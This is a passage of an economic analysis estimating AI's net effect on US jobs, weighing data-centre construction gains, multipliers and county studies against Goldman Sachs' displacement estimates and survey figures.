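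The November figures fit this pattern. Non-residential specialty trade contractors, a group that includes electricians and plumbers, added 8,800 jobs, according to Lichtenberg. Construction as a whole added about 8,000, so employment in the rest of the industry fell slightly. Makers of fabricated metals and of computer and electronic products added a combined 6,500 jobs, half of the month's gain in manufacturing. In October, computer and electronics makers alone had added 7,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

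These are small monthly changes in large industries. The specialty trades had 2,990,600 jobs in September 2026, according to FRED's *All Employees, Nonresidential Specialty Trade Contractors* (2026), so November's gain was 0.3%. Metal fabricators also supply carmakers and the defence industry, so some of their hiring may be unrelated to AI.

### Few people run a finished data centre

Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, compares the number of people who build particular data centres with the number who will run them. Bahar and Wright, in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, give figures for an older site in Nebraska, where Meta broke ground in 2017:

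| Site | Construction jobs | Operating jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | Over 4,000 at peak | Over 300 |
| Microsoft, Pecos, Texas | Over 6,000 at peak | "Hundreds" |
| Amazon, north-west Louisiana | 2,250 | 750 |
| Meta, Sarpy County, Nebraska | Over 1,300 at peak | Over 300 |

Except in Nebraska, the figures for operating jobs are promises from companies that want local support. Most of the construction figures are for peak employment, which lasts for only part of a project. If the El Paso site employed an average of 2,000 builders for three years, it would provide 6,000 person-years of work, as much as its 300 operating jobs would provide in 20 years.

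The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, argues that the building jobs are not really temporary because companies keep starting new data centres. That is right as long as they do, but total construction employment depends on how much companies are building at the time. Building the same amount each year could keep builders employed but would not add jobs, and building less would cut jobs even as the number of data centres kept rising.

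Official statistics do not give a clean count of the people who operate data centres. The Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) reports growth from 306,000 jobs in 2016 to 501,000 in 2023. More recent figures show no boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services* puts employment at 484,500 in August 2025, and the industry has since lost jobs. Total hours worked there rose 19% from 2021 to 2023 but less than 1% over the next two years, according to FRED's *Hours Worked for Information* (2026).

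This industry category, however, is much broader than data centres. It had about 56,000 private workplaces in early 2025, with fewer than nine jobs each on average. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* puts the national total at little more than 2,500 data centres, including those under construction. Most of the workplaces must be something else, such as offices that process data for clients. If those offices are cutting staff, perhaps because of AI, the cuts could mask thousands of new data-centre jobs in the category's total.

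Even a generous estimate of jobs operating data centres is small. If companies had opened 500 large data centres since 2022 and each employed 200 people, that would be 100,000 jobs, less than 0.1% of national employment.

### Jobs that AI "created" or "supported"

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that campaigns for faster adoption of AI, estimates that AI created about 119,900 jobs in 2024 and contributed to only 12,700 layoffs. ITIF's *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs* uses these figures to dispute claims of widespread unemployment. The America First Policy Institute cites ITIF research that puts construction jobs from the AI boom at more than 110,000 in 2024. By these figures, construction accounted for over 90% of the jobs that AI created, leaving fewer than 10,000 in everything else, including AI companies.

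Subtracting 12,700 from 119,900 has the same flaw as subtracting Goldman's layoff count from its construction estimate: the result is not a net effect.

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, has put the number of AI-related jobs at 640,000. Some of these jobs could have existed without AI. When a company changes a data scientist's title to "AI engineer", it gains an AI-related job but has the same number of employees. Even when the job is new, the company might otherwise have spent the money on a different employee.

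The largest totals come from multipliers, which are estimates of how many other jobs each data-centre job supports. The America First Policy Institute cites a McKinsey estimate of 3.5. PwC (2026) estimates more than 4.5 in a study commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry.

Consultants usually calculate a multiplier with an input-output model, a table of what each industry buys from the others. A data-centre operator buys electricity, repairs and security, so the model assigns it some of the jobs at those suppliers. The suppliers' own purchases add more jobs, and so does the money that all these workers spend in shops and restaurants. The total is:

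*supported jobs = direct jobs × (1 + multiplier)*

PwC put the number of direct jobs in 2024 at 1,005,080. Adding 4.5 jobs for each of those brings the total to about 5.5 million. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, promotes that figure.

The calculation describes real links between businesses, but it doesn't estimate what would happen without data centres. Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that input-output models give gross effects because they assume another worker is always available for each new job. A security guard's job at a data centre counts as supported even if the guard would otherwise have worked at a shopping centre.

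The result can't be a net gain, because applying the same multiplier to every industry would count the same workers many times, once for each industry that buys something from their employer. If each of the country's 159 million payroll jobs supported 4.5 others, the United States would have about 875 million jobs.

PwC's direct count is also about twice the official one. PwC includes data-centre services wherever companies produce them, not just in the official industry category. This is a reasonable way to count a bank's own data centre, but it requires more judgement about whom to include. PwC also had to model employment for 2023 and 2024, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis had discontinued a series PwC relied on.

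The growth in PwC's total is hard to reconcile with other data. PwC estimates that supported employment rose from 4.7 million in 2023 to 5.5 million in 2024. That increase of 800,000 would be about 40% of the jobs American employers added in a typical year of that period. Hours worked in the core data-processing industry rose by only 0.9%.

Amazon similarly told Skinner that its data-centre investments supported more than 270,000 American jobs in 2025, including builders, technicians, equipment makers, suppliers and local businesses. The figure is plausible as a count of people with some connection to Amazon's spending, but the company has an interest in a high number, and many of those people would have had work without that spending.

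### Job gains in the counties with data centres

Some economists avoid multipliers by comparing counties that have data centres with similar counties that don't. In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) used about 770 facilities and compared each host county with a weighted mix of other counties. In the May 2026 version, they estimated that a data centre's arrival raised private employment by 4% to 5%. They have since revised their employment findings, according to an August 2026 note on their *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026), so the original estimate is not a safe basis for a national total.

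In the Georgia Tech study, Yue and Zeng find an employment gain of about 3.5%. The gain builds slowly, and Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers* reports that employment rose by only 0.9% in the first three years after a data centre opened. In a county with 100,000 jobs, that would be 900 jobs at first and 3,500 later, far more than most data centres employ.

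Companies may build data centres in counties that were going to grow anyway, which would make the centres look more beneficial than they are. To account for this, *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* uses historical geography to identify places where terrain made long-distance cable routes cheap to build and where data centres could connect to them. It combines this with the growth of large data centres abroad, which local conditions in an American county cannot have caused. The places where this method predicts more data centres did not grow unusually before the modern expansion of data centres, but they later gained jobs, including in construction.

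These studies make it likely that data centres raise employment where companies build them, but they do not show how much of the gain is new to the country. If a pipefitter moves from Ohio to a host county in Virginia, Virginia gains a job and Ohio may lose one. Many of the data centres studied also opened before the AI boom.

### Competition for builders

Few construction workers were unemployed in autumn 2026, so data centre projects probably hired some of their workers away from other projects. Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026) puts construction unemployment at 3.6%, compared with 4.1% across all industries. The Associated General Contractors' *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026) reports that hourly construction wages had risen 4.3% in a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, and that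 the number of jobseekers with construction experience had dropped sharply.

Contractors in a Georgia survey said competition for workers with the skills for very large projects was affecting other developments, according to Hansen's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026). Atlanta lost more construction jobs over 12 months than any other metropolitan area, according to the Associated General Contractors' *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026), although data centres dominate construction in the state.

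But weak demand elsewhere may have freed some workers for data centres. *Construction's latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work* (Obando, 2026) attributes contractors' pessimism partly to slow demand outside the data-centre boom. Prospects worsened in October for the 88% of contractors without data-centre contracts, according to *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (Obando, 2026). If high mortgage rates had already left an electrician without houses to wire, a data-centre job adds to employment rather than drawing the electrician away from other work.

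### From gross to net construction jobs

Payroll data for the past year can show how much this distinction matters. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics counts of construction workers, which leave out most managers and office staff, for four trades close to those in Goldman's estimate:

| Trade | November 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical contractors | 867,300 | 920,000 | +52,700 |
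| Plumbing, heating and air-conditioning | 965,100 | 981,200 | +16,100 |
| Utility construction | 514,500 | 538,400 | +23,900 |
| Commercial and institutional building | 480,600 | 489,300 | +8,700 |
| The four trades together | 2,827,500 | 2,928,900 | +101,400 |
| Rest of construction | 3,254,500 | 3,295,100 | +40,600 |

The four trades gained 101,400 jobs before any adjustment. Some of that gain is seasonal, since contractors employ more people in October than in November, and some would have happened without AI. If the four trades had grown by 1.2%, like the rest of construction, they would have had about 2,862,800 workers, 66,100 fewer than they did.

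Electricians account for most of this gap. The 23,900 jobs gained in utility construction are less closely linked to data centres, because 17,100 of them were in oil and gas pipelines, while firms that build power and communication lines lost 1,300. Some of the pipelines may supply gas to power stations for data centres, but the survey doesn't record whether they do.

The next step is to allow for workers whom data centres took from other building. Each one adds a job to the four trades and, if the old employer can't find a replacement, removes one from the rest of construction. That also lowers the growth rate used for comparison, so the trend gap partly counts the same person twice. If *d* is the share of the extra workers who left such a vacancy behind, then:

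*extra jobs in the four trades = trend gap ÷ (1 + 0.87 × d)*

*net construction jobs = extra jobs × (1 − d)*

The 0.87 is the size of the four trades relative to the rest of construction. The last column applies the same adjustment to Goldman's 319,000, which assumes that its comparison works in a similar way:

| Extra workers who left an unfilled job | Extra jobs in the four trades | Net construction jobs | Net jobs if the gap is 319,000 |
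|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66,100 | 66,100 | 319,000 |
| 25% | 54,300 | 40,700 | 197,000 |
| 50% | 46,100 | 23,000 | 111,000 |
| 75% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 48,000 |

If the share is 50%, nearly two-thirds of the apparent gain disappears. No survey measures this share, but the middle rows are the most reasonable guess. Low unemployment and rising wages in construction make zero implausible, and the shortage of other projects makes 75% look high. The share has probably risen since 2025, when more people were out of work.

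A net gain in construction can still overstate the national gain, because some of the new builders may have left jobs in other industries that no one has filled. The table could also understate the gain, because it leaves out American factories that supply data centres. Fabricated metal plants had 30,900 more production workers in November 2026 than a year earlier, though makers of electrical equipment and appliances had 1,100 fewer.

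### Interest rates, electricity and other investment

AI investment can also eliminate jobs far from any data centre by raising interest rates. Such losses were less likely in 2025, when the Federal Reserve was cutting rates, than after it began raising them in September 2026. Economists can't observe the rate the Fed would have chosen without the AI boom, so any estimate of these losses depends on a model of how the Fed sets rates.

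Spending on factory construction fell in October 2026 while spending on data centres jumped, according to *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026). Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors, said other projects were "being held back". Data centres may have contributed to the fall in factory construction by raising wages and equipment prices, but tariffs and high interest rates could have stopped the same factories from being built.

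Electricity is a more direct cost. Donnelly, a blogger, cites Brookings figures for PJM, a power grid that serves about 65 million people. PJM's bill for power supply grew by $12.5 billion within a year, to $14.7 billion, and data centres may have caused almost two-thirds of the rise, or about $8 billion. That would be about $125 per person. The county study that used cable routes, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* (2026), also found higher electricity prices after data centres grew.

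If households and businesses cut other spending by the full $8 billion, the loss would equal about 38,000 jobs at the national average of $208,000 per job. The actual loss should be smaller, because households may save less instead, and the power companies that receive the money spend some of it. But such losses are too large to ignore when the gain is about 100,000 construction jobs.

### Spending by shareholders

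The effect of rising AI share prices on jobs depends on two numbers: how much AI has added to the value of Americans' shares, and how many cents of each extra dollar shareholders spend in a year. For every $1 trillion of added wealth, the calculation is:

*jobs = $1 trillion × share spent ÷ $208,000*

| Spent in a year from each extra dollar | Extra spending | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $10 billion | 48,000 |
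| 3 cents | $30 billion | 144,000 |
| 5 cents | $50 billion | 240,000 |

A few cents is a common assumption. Each row is an upper estimate, because shareholders also buy imported goods, and restaurants that gain customers may hire people who already have jobs. The gain could be smaller still if the Fed raises interest rates in response to the extra spending.

Even so, rising share prices could have supported more jobs than construction has. If AI had added $5 trillion to household wealth and people spent 3 cents of each dollar, the table would imply 720,000 jobs, more than twice Goldman's estimate for construction. That many additional jobs would be hard to reconcile with the slow job growth of 2025, unless AI or something else was removing almost as many.

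The $5 trillion is only an example, and the real figure is hard to establish even with complete market data. Investors who bought shares in chipmakers may have sold shares in other companies, and fear of competition from AI has probably made some software firms less valuable. The effect on spending depends on how much richer AI has made shareholders overall, which is less than the rise in value of the companies that gained.

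## Adding the losses and gains together

In mid-2026 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was removing about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects most. Data-centre construction may have added between 9,000 and 18,000 a month, without subtracting builders who left other jobs, so the net effect could be a small loss or a small gain. Most of the published totals that show a clearer loss or gain combine figures that shouldn't be added together.

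### How Goldman got to 16,000 jobs a month

Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) reports that AI reduced payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, reports that in Goldman's estimate, displacement (which Goldman calls substitution) removed about 25,000 jobs a month and augmentation added back about 9,000.

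Elsie Peng, the Goldman economist who wrote the study, combined a score for how far AI could displace workers in each occupation with a complementarity index from economists at the International Monetary Fund. The index measures how far AI can help with a job that still needs a person's judgement, creativity or social skills. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but AI is more likely to augment designers because they visit sites and do less structured work. Insurance claims clerks and bill collectors have some of the highest substitution scores, while judges and construction managers rank high for augmentation.

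A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such scores can produce a number of jobs. Here the substitution score is *exposure × (1 − complementarity)*, and the augmentation score is *exposure × complementarity*:

| Occupation | Jobs | Exposure | Complementarity | Substitution | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 1 million | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Design | 1 million | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

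An economist then uses a regression to estimate how employment growth varies with the two scores. Suppose annual growth is 1 percentage point lower for each full point on the substitution score and 0.5 percentage points higher for each full point on the augmentation score. Substitution then removes 8,800 jobs a year across the two occupations and augmentation adds 3,600, for a net loss of 5,200. Customer service loses 5,600 jobs and design gains 400.

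Goldman also inferred its 25,000 and 9,000 figures from a regression rather than by counting jobs. Like other comparisons between occupations, this method can miss any effect AI had on all of them equally.

In December 2025, Goldman's economists still saw no economy-wide relationship between AI exposure and labour market outcomes, according to Fortune (2025), but in April 2026 they found an effect. Using two scores may explain the change. A single exposure score puts claims clerks and lawyers in the same group, so gains in one occupation can hide losses in the other. The later study also had a few more months of data.

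The unemployment figure is consistent with the job figure if every missing job leaves one more person looking for work. Over 12 months, 16,000 jobs a month adds up to 192,000, or 0.11% of a labour force of 170.5 million, which matches Goldman's 0.1 points. If some of those people retired or went back to college instead, the unemployment rate would rise by less.

Peng thought the true loss was probably smaller than 16,000. The estimate does not fully capture hiring for data-centre construction, or the extra demand for workers when AI raises productivity and incomes.

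### Construction is outside the 11,000

Goldman's next monthly figure, published at the end of May 2026, was a net loss of about 11,000 jobs. Lichtenberg attributed the improvement to data-centre construction, which Goldman thought was adding roughly 9,000 jobs a month. But the caption to the article's main image describes the 11,000 as jobs lost "in AI-affected industries", which would exclude construction.

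The caption is almost certainly right. In a Goldman Sachs podcast, Joseph Briggs, one of the economists behind the figure, described a drag of 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month across sectors such as technology, management consulting and graphic design. Lichtenberg also limited the 11,000 to AI-affected industries in a December article.

The arithmetic also supports this reading. Adding 9,000 construction jobs to a loss of 16,000 would leave a loss of 7,000, not 11,000. If the 11,000 already included those construction jobs, the affected industries would be losing 20,000 a month, well above Briggs's range. The figures are easy to confuse because Goldman published two unrelated figures of 9,000 within two months, one for augmentation and one for construction.

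The change from 16,000 to 11,000 may not be an improvement, because Peng's study compared occupations throughout the economy, while the later figure covers only certain industries. A hospital billing clerk, for example, could affect the April estimate but not the May one.

The latest monthly estimate Lichtenberg quoted in December was still 11,000 jobs, which may have been out of date. Between the two articles, the share of establishments using AI rose from 19.5% to 25.0%. If the drag had grown in proportion, it would have reached about 14,000 jobs a month. By December Goldman had also found that industries with higher AI adoption had weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, a relationship it called statistically significant.

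### Executives' estimates of net job changes

For *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026), Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, surveyed 935 executives in four countries, in five industries where it expected AI to have large effects soon. They reported that over 12 months AI had led their companies to eliminate 11% of jobs and leave another 12% unfilled, while new hires equalled 18%. The bank puts the net loss at 4%, although the rounded figures give 5%. American companies, however, reported a net gain of 2%.

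That gain cannot apply to the whole country. Two per cent of all payroll jobs is 3.2 million, but employers added only about 116,000 jobs in 2025. The companies had all used AI for at least a year, and the five industries included health care, which was hiring quickly for other reasons.

The executives' answers seem high, even for companies that use AI heavily. American employers hire the equivalent of about 40% of their workforce each year, so if AI led them to hire 18%, that would be nearly half of normal hiring. Some executives may have counted everyone who joined or left while the company was introducing AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, most American executives had seen no effect from AI on employment over three years.

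Morgan Stanley's second survey covered banking, software, computer hardware, semiconductors and professional services. Pound Sterling Live reports a net job loss of 5%, but this is an average for several countries, so it doesn't show whether American firms gained or lost jobs. A worldwide survey by S&P Global is even less useful for a national total because it compares numbers of firms, not jobs. The share of firms reporting job losses over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains.

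### Estimates that find a net gain

ITIF (2025) concluded, contrary to Goldman, that AI added more jobs than it eliminated in 2024. It compared the 119,900 jobs it credits to AI that year with the 12,700 layoffs attributed to AI. About 8,900 of the jobs were for people who develop, train and run AI models, and the rest were in data-centre construction.

The construction figure depends on an assumption of about 1,500 workers per large data centre, so 110,000 jobs is equivalent to about 73 sites under construction at once. As with Goldman's construction and layoff totals, subtracting one of ITIF's figures from the other does not give AI's net effect on jobs. If only half of the construction jobs were additional, AI would have created about 64,000 jobs. The layoffs would have cancelled that whole gain if AI had also reduced hiring by only 4,300 jobs a month.

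ITIF also argues that technology has no effect on total employment after an adjustment of about two years. Daron Acemoglu, whose work on tasks underlies much of this research, said in the Goldman podcast that no law of economics guarantees that new jobs will match the ones lost. Even if ITIF is right, the adjustment would still be under way, because most firms that use AI adopted it within the past two years.

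The largest estimate of a gain, in The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, is about one million new American jobs, against roughly 200,000 layoffs. The main components, listed in Bolt's *One Million Jobs, Zero Apocalypse* (2026), are about 320,000 jobs above trend since 2023 in industries that build and equip data centres, and about 730,000 above trend since 2022 in professional roles such as software developers, engineers and data scientists.

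The professional jobs account for most of the million, and they are the hardest to attribute to AI. Software developers and data scientists build AI systems, but they also do much work unrelated to AI. The total also depends on which occupations are included, because in any period some grow faster than their trend and others more slowly. The Burning Glass Institute compared all white-collar employment with its trend and found 1.5 million jobs missing. Both figures could be accurate, since the million covers only a group of growing occupations within white-collar work, but neither measures the net effect of AI.

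Federal Reserve and academic researchers have mostly studied differences between groups of workers or firms. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues comes closest to a national total, and its results imply a loss of about 144,000 jobs over three years.

### Errors that distort the total

Adding announced layoffs to a modelled drag on employment can count the same job twice. Employers blamed AI for about 142,000 planned cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, and Goldman's estimated drag of 11,000 jobs a month would come to 121,000 over the same period. Together they give about 263,000 lost jobs, but a claims clerk laid off by an insurer in May could be in both figures.

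Gains can overlap too. Many of the people in LinkedIn's 640,000 AI-related jobs are engineers and data scientists, so adding that figure to The Economist's 730,000 professional roles would count them twice.

It is also an error to mix the number of people in work with the change in that number. ITIF's 110,000 construction jobs are a year's total, not an increase over the year before. If the same number of people had worked on data centres in 2025, adding the two years would give 220,000 jobs even with no growth in employment. Different starting dates cause a similar problem. Goldman's construction estimate starts in 2022 and its layoff count in May 2023, while Peng's drag covers only the year before April 2026.

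Some writers also treat a relative gain as a national one. In a later article, ITIF cites the Ramp and Revelio Labs research as evidence against the claim that AI is destroying jobs. In that research, companies that used AI intensively increased their total headcount by 10.2% over two years, but some of that growth may have reduced employment at rival companies.

### A monthly ledger in three cases

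Using only monthly changes for the second half of 2026, and leaving out layoff announcements, can avoid most of these errors. Goldman estimates a drag of 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries. The rise in its construction estimate between June and December implies a gain of 18,000 jobs a month, if all of the rise was new hiring.

| Jobs per month | Affected industries only | With construction | With construction cut and other effects |
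|---|---|---|---|
| AI-affected industries | −11,000 | −11,000 | −11,000 |
| Data-centre construction | – | +18,000 | +6,300 |
| Effects nobody has measured well | – | – | −5,000 to +14,500 |
| Net | −11,000 | +7,000 | −9,700 to +9,800 |

In the last column, half of the extra builders left jobs that nobody filled. That leaves only about 35% of the measured construction gain, because those departures also lower the trend that economists use for comparison.

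The range for the other effects is a rough judgement:

| Effect, jobs per month | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers filling jobs that would have stayed vacant | 0 | +5,500 |
| Spending by shareholders | 0 | +6,000 |
| Staff at AI companies and equipment factories | +1,000 | +3,000 |
| Higher electricity bills | −3,000 | 0 |
| Higher interest rates | −3,000 | 0 |
| Total | −5,000 | +14,500 |

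The high figure for shareholders assumes that AI adds $1 trillion to household wealth in a year and that people spend 3 cents of each extra dollar. That spending would support up to 12,000 jobs a month, and the table includes half of them to allow for imports and for people who leave other jobs to take these.

The low figure for AI companies and factories is close to ITIF's 8,900 AI jobs in 2024, spread over 12 months. The high figure adds recent growth in metal fabrication, as if AI had caused all of it. The electricity figure comes from the estimate that data centres added about $8 billion to one large grid's annual power costs, and the interest-rate figure is a guess.

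The effects are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges, so the true figure is probably between the two totals. But the ranges could be wrong, especially those for share prices and interest rates.

The table includes displaced workers because, if the gains are adjusted for builders who changed jobs, the losses should be adjusted for displaced workers who found new ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, quotes Goldman's description of the labour market as a "slightly softer low-hire, low-fire form of full employment". When few people are available to work, data centres have to recruit builders from other employers. But some employers will then have vacancies that are hard to fill, and a displaced worker, such as a former claims clerk, may take one.

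An analyst who reduces the construction gain but counts every displaced office worker as a lost job will therefore exaggerate the net loss. If half of the construction workers left jobs that stay unfilled, and there are no other effects, the net loss is 4,700 jobs a month. If half of the displaced office workers also fill jobs that would otherwise have stayed vacant, the result is a net gain of 800 jobs a month. But the national hires rate is low, so fewer than half may find such jobs.

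### What changes the sign

Including construction turns the loss into a gain only if construction is growing quickly. Goldman's economists said in June that data centres were adding 9,000 jobs a month, a rate that would have added 54,000 over six months. The other 53,000 of the increase in Goldman's estimate would have come from revisions or from weakness elsewhere in construction.

These are the results with each pace, before any of the unmeasured effects:

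| Extra builders who left an unfilled job | Net at 9,000 a month | Net at 18,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2,000 | +7,000 |
| 25% | −5,500 | +100 |
| 50% | −7,900 | −4,700 |
| 75% | −9,600 | −8,300 |

At the faster pace, the net gain in jobs becomes a net loss once about a quarter of the extra builders leave jobs that go unfilled. If the drag is Peng's 16,000 rather than 11,000, this happens at only 6%. At the slower pace, construction cannot offset the losses even if every extra builder would otherwise have been out of work.

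The payroll data suggest that 18,000 is too high. The four trades closest to Goldman's group gained about 9,200 workers a month between November 2025 and October 2026, and only about 6,000 of those came from growing faster than the rest of construction. The differences between the two measures are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

If construction grows by 9,000 jobs a month and half of the builders leave jobs that go unfilled, the other effects would have to add 7,900 jobs a month to bring the net effect to zero. That is within the range in the ledger, but shareholders' spending, displaced workers finding other jobs, or both would have to contribute substantially. Whether the net effect is positive or negative therefore depends more on the unmeasured effects than on the choice between Goldman's two estimates of the drag.

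### From a monthly change to a total

The monthly figures show how fast AI's net effect on jobs was changing in late 2026, not how many jobs AI had added or removed by then. A rough total is a loss of 280,000 jobs, assuming Peng's figure of 16,000 a month for the 12 months to March 2026 and the later figure of 11,000 a month for the eight months to November.

| Extra builders who left an unfilled job | Net construction jobs since 2022 | Loss since April 2025 | Balance |
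|---|---|---|---|
| None | +319,000 | −280,000 | +39,000 |
| 25% | +197,000 | −280,000 | −83,000 |
| 50% | +111,000 | −280,000 | −169,000 |

These balances include construction jobs since 2022 but no displacement before April 2025, so they are too favourable to AI in that respect. They also leave out all the unmeasured effects, which could easily be larger than the balances. For example, an AI-driven rise of about $2.3 trillion in household wealth would offset the loss of 169,000 jobs, if people spent 3 cents of each extra dollar and half of the jobs this spending supported would not otherwise have existed. Even without that offset, the loss would be only about 0.1% of American payroll jobs.
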